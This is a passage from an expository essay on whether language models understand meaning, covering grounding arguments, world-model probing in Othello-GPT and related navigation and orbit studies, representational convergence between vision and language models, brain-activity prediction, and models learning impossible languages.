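According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), the most commonly accepted view is that models trained only on text fail to solve the grounding problem. Few of the leading models are still trained only on text. Bender and Koller said their argument doesn't cover systems that learn from more than form, and they welcomed work with photographs and conversation. Their argument applies to a model that has only been pretrained on text, and much less clearly to a chatbot that has also learned from images, human ratings and the results of its own programs.

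Captioned pictures give a model the most obvious thing the octopus lacked, a link between words and the objects they refer to, so a model trained on them can pick out a coconut. Tools matter most for code. The model in Bender and Koller's Java example saw programs without their outputs. A model that can run a program and read the output has both, which mostly solves the grounding problem for code, because a program's meaning is what it does.

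Human feedback adds a signal about whether communication worked. Bender and Koller thought such a signal was essential for children learning language. They cite an experiment in which babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a Mandarin speaker played with them, but not when they heard the language on television. Ratings are a weak substitute for such contact, since most raters judge a finished answer and don't share a room or a task with the model.

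None of this training replaces information about the situation at hand. In Cheng and Cotterell's pronoun test, models trained on pictures did no better than those trained on text alone, because none of them was shown the scene.

### What scale can add

Whether a larger network trained on more text would understand more depends on what meaning is.

| What gives a word its meaning | What more text and larger networks add |
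|---|---|
| A link to intents that concern the world outside language | nothing, if text doesn't reveal the link |
| Its role among other concepts | more of the role, in finer detail |
| A history that leads back to the thing | nothing, since a tiny model's words have the same history |
| Internal states that training kept because they track the thing | something, if better prediction or more reward requires tracking it |
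| The speaker's intentions | nothing, unless larger networks form them |

Externalism is the easiest way for supporters of scaling to give a model's words reference, but it doesn't explain what scaling improves. It gives "bear" the same reference in GPT-2 as in the newest model, even though GPT-2 recommended punching the bear, so reference isn't what improved between the two.

Conceptual role theory fits the scaling hypothesis best because it makes understanding a matter of degree. It also predicts that the relations among a network's internal states should become more like those among human concepts as its loss falls. Piantadosi and Hill report that this had happened in the models available by 2022, and the better maps in larger Llama models also support the prediction. Someone who thinks meaning is reference alone can accept all of this but deny that it is progress in understanding. *On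 the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this disagreement back to Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what a word refers to from its sense, the way it presents the thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but astronomers had to discover this. A network trained on text could learn a good deal about how the two phrases differ without observing Venus.

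## Othello-GPT: a board learned from lists of moves

Much of the argument about the octopus depends on what a network's internal states represent. In a world as small as a board game, researchers can check this completely. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a Transformer on lists of Othello moves and then looked for a representation of the board in its internal states.

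In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves shows directly which squares are full but not who holds them. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the whole board, not just on the previous move.

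The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, written as sequences of squares such as C5 or D6. There are 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre. Li and colleagues gave it no rules and no picture of the board, and didn't tell it that B4 is next to C4. Its only task was to predict the next token. Since the moves were random, the best strategy was to spread the probability over all the legal moves and no others.

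On new games, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. An untrained network of the same design chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On sequences missing from its training data, this copy chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

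### Reading the board

After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces a list of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about at least 25% of squares when applied to an untrained network, and guessing that every square is empty would be wrong 47% of the time. The untrained network does better than that guess because even random calculations preserve some information about the moves.

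These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the 512 numbers, misclassified about 20% of squares or more, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler form. They trained linear probes to classify each square as empty, "mine" (held by the player whose turn it was) or "yours", and these probes were right up to 99.6% of the time.

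"Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A probe for colour has to combine "mine or yours" with "odd or even turn", which no weighted sum can do. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colours of the others would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured for linear probes of black and white. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong feature.

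### Why editing matters more than reading

As with the maps of real places, the network might never use the information a probe finds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery in Othello-GPT with finding two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that exactly matches your current game. You could test whether your opponent uses the grid by swapping one of the seeds and seeing whether their next move changes.

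Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Partway through the network's calculation, they adjusted its activity until the probe showed a different colour for one chosen square. They did the same at each later layer, then checked whether the network's predictions fit the edited board. For a board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Measured against the edited board, the predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

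They also edited the activity to represent positions that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the training games can't have contained any of these positions. Nanda and colleagues then got much the same effect simply by adding directions to the network's activity. Adding the "mine" direction flipped a disc and left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and left 0.02 errors.

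The network also seems to have ways of finding legal moves besides using its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler methods may work at this stage, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network apparently uses both the board and simpler methods.

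### Is the meaning in the network or in the probe?

Another problem is that a powerful probe might learn to play through the game and work out the board itself, even if the activity contained only a record of the moves. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) presents a test for this that uses computer programs instead of games.

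Their programs control a robot on a grid with five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. Each of the 500,000 training examples gave five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program of 6 to 10 instructions that turns each starting grid into its final one. The text never showed the grid between two instructions. A Transformer with 350 million parameters learned to write a correct program for 92.4% of new examples. Probes used the model's activity as it wrote to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. One type of probe averaged 79.1% accuracy across the three.

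Jin and Rinard then changed what the instructions meant. In one version they swapped left and right, and in another they gave all five instructions new meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. They calculated where the robot would have gone and trained new probes to find this in the same activity as before. Accuracy fell to 76.7% with left and right swapped and to 66.7% with all five changed. If the activity were only a record of the instructions, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones.

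At least some of the meaning was therefore in the network. The amount is harder to determine, because a probe that scores 66.7% on invented meanings must get much of that score from its own calculations or from easy guesses. The most powerful probes scored only about 6 points lower on the invented meanings. Jin and Rinard also didn't edit the network's activity, so they didn't show that it uses what the probes found.

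Jin and Rinard's experiment weakens one of Bender and Koller's claims. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn what programs mean from programs paired with tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's network learned something about what individual instructions do just by predicting the next token.

### Many local rules

A programmer would find legal Othello moves with a short procedure that replays the game, flips the trapped discs and then checks every empty square. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that the network instead uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, if someone has played on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one rule pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". If B4 or C4 is actually "mine",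 later layers have to correct the mistake.

The second half of the calculation, from board to moves, looks similar. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and Lin and colleagues found 610 units in the network that detect small groups of these patterns almost perfectly. Other units respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only separate rules like these.

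Readers who commented on the work gave two good reasons not to take this as evidence against a world model. First, a game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers and can't start from the finished board it calculated for the previous move, so it has to estimate the whole board in parallel. Many overlapping rules may be close to the best way of doing that. Second, an ordinary program for checking moves would look like a long series of local checks to anyone who watched the processor without seeing the source code.

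The local rules do explain why the network makes mistakes that a short program would not. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, rather than checking only its top choice, and found that this total rises during the game to 7.1% at move 58. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sensibly allows for a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour, with unreliable rules of thumb explaining the rest. GPT-3's arithmetic suggested a similar mixture.

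Some networks do more than apply local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess program. They found that it represents its own best future moves and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. But Leela receives the board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct it from a list of moves.

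### Good directions from an incoherent map

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model has captured the world behind them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model which is exactly right about every possible next token must have recovered all the rules of its world. This supports Branwen's argument for ideal predictors, but the argument is weaker for real ones because the proof doesn't extend to a model that is almost exactly right.

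They tested this on a map of Manhattan, represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained Transformers on sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from the shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and some from random walks. Almost every next turn the models predicted was legal, and linear probes found the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

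Vafa and colleagues' main new test compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. They counted a pair as a failure if the model allowed any of 30 sampled continuations after one route but not the other. In a second test, they occasionally replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, forcing a detour. They also ran both tests on Othello networks.

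| Training data | Training sequences | Score for same place, same continuations | Valid routes or games, no detours | With 1% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 99% | 69% |
| Manhattan, simulated traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 96% | 52% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 99% | 99% |
| Othello, championship games | about 112,000 | 0.00 | 100% | 66% |
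| Othello, random games | 20 million | 0.98 | 100% | 99% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map had streets that left intersections in impossible directions and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. When they added errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips alone don't explain the model's mistakes.

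The test is strict, since a single mismatch among 30 continuations counts as a failure. The random-walk model passed only half the time, yet it produced valid routes for 97% of trips when random detours replaced half its turns. A model's map can apparently be incoherent in places and still be good enough for navigation.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reconciles the Othello and Manhattan results by proposing that a model recovers the structure of its world to the extent that its training data require it. Random play reaches strange positions where a model's shortcuts fail, while experts and taxi drivers keep to sensible moves and routes. The random data sets were also the largest, which confounds the comparison, but size can't be the whole explanation. The simulated-traffic model had ten times as many training sequences as the shortest-route model and about 17 times as many parameters, yet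 it was no more coherent.

This is a difficulty for the scaling hypothesis, because people write with a purpose, so most text resembles championship games more than random ones. Training on more such text might improve a model's predictions without correcting its internal map. However, the internet is far more varied than a file of taxi routes, and it includes many mistakes and digressions.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

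In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planets' positions in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be exact).

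Next they trained the network further to report the strength of the force on a planet, and used a search program to find the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. All were nonsense, and three didn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when it was applied to the answers of a simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities.

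Vafa and colleagues prefer this kind of test to probing because it shows what a network relies on when it learns a new task. They further trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board. The networks often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board often matched those on the real one. A network may keep only as much information about the world as its task requires. Learning to predict moves still helped a Transformer learn to judge which colour had more discs. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network trained from scratch.

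Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure with orbits partly on how Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions had no more in common than two distant ones. The network never fully learned which tokens were close together, and without accurate distances it couldn't have found a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

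What the network learned then depended on how much of the past it could use. With 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), because a good prediction from two positions requires the planet's acceleration, which depends on the force. The network with the longer history also made better predictions, since fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

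This result limits the assumption of modelling more than the original failure does. The network had learned a real regularity of its world, Kepler's ellipses. But lower prediction error favoured this description of the orbits over the mechanism that produces them. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the mechanism would carry over to situations very different from the training data.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the remaining numbers. Most of the predictions were poor and fitted no sensible law, although models of that generation could easily state Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and current models are considerably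 stronger.

### Do larger models have more coherent world models?

A model doesn't need to be large to learn the Othello board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work found a representation of the board even in a single-layer Transformer, and a clearer one in deeper models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

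*From Word to World* (2025) tested how well language models predict the next state of environments described in text. In highly structured environments, models with 1.5 billion parameters had already learned the main rules, and larger ones were only slightly better. In open-ended environments, accuracy kept improving with model size, and the models needed far more training examples.

The evidence from stories is less clear. Early tests asked models to track objects as people moved them between boxes, and those trained only on text failed even at 175 billion parameters. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities in natural stories. The earlier failures may have had as much to do with the artificial task as with the models' size.

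These studies mostly measure accuracy, which can be high without coherence. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter test to language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored only 0.21 for consistency. Llama 3's score on this measure rose from 0.18 to 0.25 as it grew from 8 to 70 billion parameters, while its score for telling different situations apart rose from 0.23 to 0.57. Coherence improved with size here, but later than puzzle solving did. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

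Looking for a world model inside a frontier system is much harder. As Liu and colleagues note, probing requires researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. An Othello researcher can calculate the correct board after every move and use it to train the probe, but researchers have no similar set of correct answers for everything a chatbot might represent during a conversation about a divorce.

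### From a board to understanding

*Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, a model has one if researchers can decode the state of the world from its activity. In the strong sense, the representation must also be coherent, affect the output and carry over to new situations. The Othello-GPT trained on random games comes close to having a world model in the strong sense. It shows that a network trained only to predict tokens can build a model of what produced them. But the orbit and Manhattan networks predicted very well with much poorer world models, so good prediction doesn't guarantee a good world model.

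The Othello board also meets Yetman's conditions for a representation, because it carries information that the network uses reliably, even in impossible positions. The AI researcher Andrew Ng went further, taking the Othello work as evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this if "understanding" means using such a representation within its own domain. It adds that the experiments don't show whether the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, a separate ability that people often mean by "understanding".

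Functionalists can count Othello-GPT as modest support, since part of the network's organisation matches part of what a player does, though Searle would see only more symbols. Othello is also an easy case for functionalists, because structure is nearly all there is to know about the game. A disc can be plastic, a bottle top or a number in a computer, as long as it changes colour when trapped, whereas a coconut also has a taste and a weight.

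## Do different networks, and brains, arrive at the same representations?

Researchers can't check a network trained on the internet against a known answer, the way they can check an Othello network against the board, but they can compare networks with each other. If a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text treat the same things as similar, both have probably learned something about the world that pictures and text describe.

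*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same reality, and a large enough network should be able to infer that reality from either. If this is right, a network trained only on text is at much less of a disadvantage than Bender and Koller's octopus example suggests.

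### Comparing neighbours

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as similar. A vision model's numbers can't be compared directly with a language model's, since the two models use different coordinates. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model places close together. They gave the pictures to one model and the captions to the other, found each item's k nearest neighbours in both, and counted the overlap:

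score = average over all items of (neighbours in common) / k

In an invented example with five items and k = 2, the vision model compares the items mostly by shape and colour, and the language model mostly by topic.

| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | basketball, lemon | lemon, banana | 1 |
| Lemon | tennis ball, banana | orange, banana | 1 |
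| Banana | lemon, tennis ball | orange, lemon | 1 |
| Basketball | orange, tennis ball | tennis ball, orange | 2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, basketball | basketball, orange | 1 |

The two models' neighbour lists share 6 of 10 entries, a score of 0.6. Random lists would score 0.5 on average, because each list contains two of only four possible neighbours. In general, the chance score is k/(n − 1) for n items with k neighbours listed for each.

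Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10, which makes the chance score about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the scores rose only to 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

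### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Suppose a network has to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from random moments. The best it can do is to make the similarity of a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

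PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If cups and saucers each appear in 1% of scenes, chance would put them together in 0.01% of scenes. If they appear together in 0.5%, that is 50 times as often as chance predicts, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is about 5.6 bits. When every scene has exactly one picture and one description, pictures of cups and saucers occur together as often as their descriptions do, so a network trained on either learns the same similarities.

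Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues cite a total solar eclipse, which words can't fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture. The proof is also about networks that learn by comparing pairs of observations, and language models don't learn that way. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text network with 109 million parameters and a different training objective matched vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. If so, next-token prediction is a slow route to convergence, and the training objective can matter more than a large increase in scale.

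### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks organise things in the same way, we should be able to match their embeddings without being told which ones correspond, much as one might match two unlabelled maps of the same country by the pattern of the towns. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of text models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their program, vec2vec, received a million embeddings from each model, computed from two sets of texts with none in common. It learned to convert one model's embeddings into the other's under three main constraints. The converted embeddings had to be indistinguishable from the other model's real ones, the distances between them had to be preserved, and converting them back had to return the originals.

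For most pairs of models, more than 90% of the converted embeddings of new texts were closer to the correct target than to any of about 8,000 alternatives. This is much stronger evidence of shared structure than having a few neighbours in common. But all these models learned from text, and some pairs were so alike that their embeddings matched almost perfectly without conversion. Results were much more uneven with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions together, and for some pairs vec2vec almost never found the right match.

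Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, tried the harder task of matching pictures to captions with no examples of which go together. Phillip Isola, who also worked on the original hypothesis, is a co-author. Their method sorts each model's embeddings into 30 clusters, matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another, and then refines the match item by item. After matching, an average of 15% of the captions were closer to a picture than its own caption was, compared with 50% for random matching and 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures. The matching sorted small photographs into ten categories with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

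Schnaus and colleagues' result bears on the objection that a map learned from text needs a few fixed points from outside the text. They found rough fixed points using only the patterns in picture and text embeddings. But a network trained only on text has no picture embeddings to match against.

### Larger collections and fairer comparisons

Several groups have since tested whether the original result was an artefact of how similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons large networks can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures give higher scores by chance when embeddings are longer. Deeper networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. If one network has 24 layers and the other has 32, they report the highest of 768 scores, and the highest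 score tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions many times, repeating the whole analysis on each shuffled set, and counting only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. On measures that compare the overall pattern of similarities, most of the trend disappeared. On one common measure of this kind, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Scores for shared neighbours, however, hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

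Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, showed that an item's "nearest neighbours" may not be very similar to it. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the collection, and some have little in common with the item because nothing closer is available. When they searched 15 million items instead, the score for one vision model paired with one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 or more in collections of this size, so the measure doesn't simply break down at that scale.

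When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the larger collection as neighbors, agreement between vision and language models held steady. Both kinds of model group cars together, but they arrange the cars differently within the group. Longer captions narrowed the gap between the models, but the gains stopped at about 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning. Wikipedia's short, noisy captions may be part of the reason. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated the comparison with careful, detailed captions. Among 21 language models, agreement with a vision model rose with scores on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.66) but not significantly with scores on a test of arithmetic word problems. Agreement for the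 best pairs was above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. It was again measured on collections of 1,024 items, so the results support convergence on broad categories but do not answer the objection about fine detail.

### Predicting brain activity

Huh and colleagues extend their hypothesis to brains, which face much the same problem of finding structure in images, sounds and words. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that, if this is right, larger models should match brain recordings better than smaller ones, and so should models trained on more tasks or on more than one kind of data.

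Researchers usually test whether a language model's representations match a brain's by predicting the brain's activity from the model's. They record the brain activity of people listening to a story, run the same story through the model, and take the model's internal activity at each word. For each spot in the brain, they fit a weighted sum of the model's activity values to part of the recording, then check how well the same weights predict the rest.

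Such predictions can be surprisingly good. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models and found that those that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. Predictions improve slowly with scale. Richard Antonello and colleagues reported in 2023 that increasing the size of language models 240-fold, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, improved predictions of brain scans by about 15%.

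A language model can predict brain activity well without performing the same computation as the brain. Crickets chirp faster in warm weather, so their chirping predicts a thermometer's reading, even though crickets and thermometers respond to temperature in different ways. Similarly, a language model and a brain both respond to the story, and a weighted sum with thousands of adjustable weights can pick out almost anything in the story that affects both. These shared influences can be very simple. Using data from earlier studies, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that sentence length and a word's position in the sentence accounted for everything that an untrained language model had seemed to explain about the brain.

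Gröger and colleagues mention related problems, including evidence that the choice of similarity measure can change which model looks most like a brain. Researchers also can't precisely edit a listener's brain activity to check what it does, the way they edited Othello-GPT's internal board.

### Are trained networks a second realisation?

Putnam's case for multiple realizability relied on octopuses and imagined machines. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) call trained networks the "most plausible examples" so far of artificial systems that realise human psychological capacities. They cite the networks' predictions of brain activity, along with evidence that language models represent and use the grammatical structure of sentences. They don't claim to have shown that any particular network shares a capacity with people, and they say that showing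 this would take more detailed work.

Most of McGrath and Russin's paper concerns what would follow if networks did arrive at the same representations as brains. Many philosophers have inferred that if a mind can run on different hardware, psychologists can ignore the hardware. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn relied on this in 1988 to dismiss neural networks as mere implementations of a theory that psychologists would have to work out separately. McGrath and Russin respond with an analogy to chess. The rules don't depend on what the pieces are made of, but someone who had to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from the fact that eight of each side's pieces look the same. They argue that psychologists are in the same position, so both brains and networks can be evidence about the mind.

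McGrath and Russin also answer philosophers who deny that the same mental state ever has different physical realisations. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do, so two species that share a mental state may well share the brain state too. Extending this argument to a computer chip would require saying that anything that functions as a prefrontal cortex is one. But then a prefrontal cortex could be made of neurons or silicon, which is the kind of multiple realisation Bechtel and Mundale wanted to reject.

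This reply is convincing, but it assumes a case in which a brain and a chip do the same thing, and whether they do depends on how specifically the function is defined. Phones and people both recognise faces, but few networks come close to matching people if the function includes how the system learned, which things it confuses and how it fails. Comparing what people and networks can learn is one way to examine the match in more detail.

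### Languages no person could learn

Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition think people can learn only certain kinds of language. For example, no known language forms a negative by putting a word in the third position after the verb. There is some evidence that people's brains process such counting rules differently from ordinary grammar. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors argued that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, so we can learn little about human language from them.

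Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on systematically altered English. In one version, the verb ending moved four words to the right, giving "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". The models learned the altered languages less well than English, which seemed to count against Chomsky. But *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that complicates this result. One critic argued that Kallini's team should have compared their counting rule with an ordinary grammatical rule that also links distant words, not with a rule about adjacent words. In another study, an impossible version of Italian was slightly easier for a GPT-2 model than real Italian.

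Leivada and colleagues tested eight models on single sentences, comparing "a glass of cold water" with the ungrammatical "a glass of water cold" and with "a glass of cold tears" and "a glass of cold laptops". If probability tracked grammar, the ungrammatical version should have been the least probable. Instead, the models assigned a lower probability to the laptops version and about the same probability to the tears version. A low probability is therefore not a reliable sign of bad grammar. The models might still be able to tell an ungrammatical sentence from an odd one, since a person would also be surprised by the laptops but would know that the sentence was grammatical.

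Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained larger models on the kind of altered English that Kallini's team had used. The table gives the increase in perplexity over the matching version of ordinary English.

| Change to English | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb ending moved four words on | 32.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
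| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Words shuffled by a fixed rule | 58.3% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Words shuffled at random | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models master impossible languages because they rely on meaning more than on grammar. The paper's title overstates the result. The 14-billion-parameter model still has a 17% gap on sentences shuffled by a fixed rule, or about 0.16 nats per token, which is more than the improvement the Chinchilla formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of size. The Qwen models had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so they were learning a code for languages they knew, as an English speaker might learn to write backwards. The largest improvement is between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, and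 the gap for the fixed shuffle then hardly changes up to 7 billion parameters.

Still, there is a mathematical reason to expect the gaps to close. If a fixed, reversible rule scrambles sentences, each scrambled sentence is exactly as probable as its original. An ideal predictor that knew the rule would therefore have the same total loss on both languages. Only random shuffling adds uncertainty that no predictor can remove, and it is the one change whose gap did not shrink as the Qwen models grew. So a network that gets closer to ideal prediction should become less like a person in this respect, because people struggle with scrambled languages due to limits that a network doesn't need in order to predict well.

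This supports Chomsky's view of how networks learn, but it doesn't settle what they have learned. Two people can play the same piano piece even if only one of them could also have learned it backwards. Functionalists can ignore this difference if they think understanding English depends on what a speaker does with English, but not if they count the capacity to learn as part of the organisation that matters for understanding.

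### What convergence would mean for functionalism

Convergence matters to functionalists because a low loss doesn't by itself reveal a network's internal organisation. If nearly every network that predicts well is organised in much the same way, a low loss is evidence about that organisation. So far, the evidence supports convergence among networks trained on the same kind of data, but between image and text networks it does so only for broad categories.

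Even complete agreement wouldn't settle what the shared states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem that Fodor raised. Suppose some state occurs in an animal's brain whenever it sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the horse is a mistake, but correlation alone can't tell us why it doesn't mean "dog or badly lit horse". Two networks that made the same mistake would agree perfectly. Landau and Keren think that what the state means depends on what the rest of the system uses it for, which a comparison of neighbours doesn't measure.

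Huh and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers fed the output of a vision model into a language model through a single linear conversion. The language model could then caption pictures and answer questions about them. The conversion needed training, but it was simple enough that the language model must already have been able to use most of what it received. This is evidence that the two models' representations play at least partly the same role. However, Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks functioned alike even though their internal representations didn't match, so representations can play the same role without having the same geometry.

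Functionalism could therefore be true or false whether or not the Platonic hypothesis holds. If the representations in vision and language models always differ in detail, a functionalist can say that the models are in different states, or that the details don't matter. If the representations match completely, someone who follows Searle can still say that both models are following the same rules without understanding anything.

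## Replacing neurons with chips: does the material matter?

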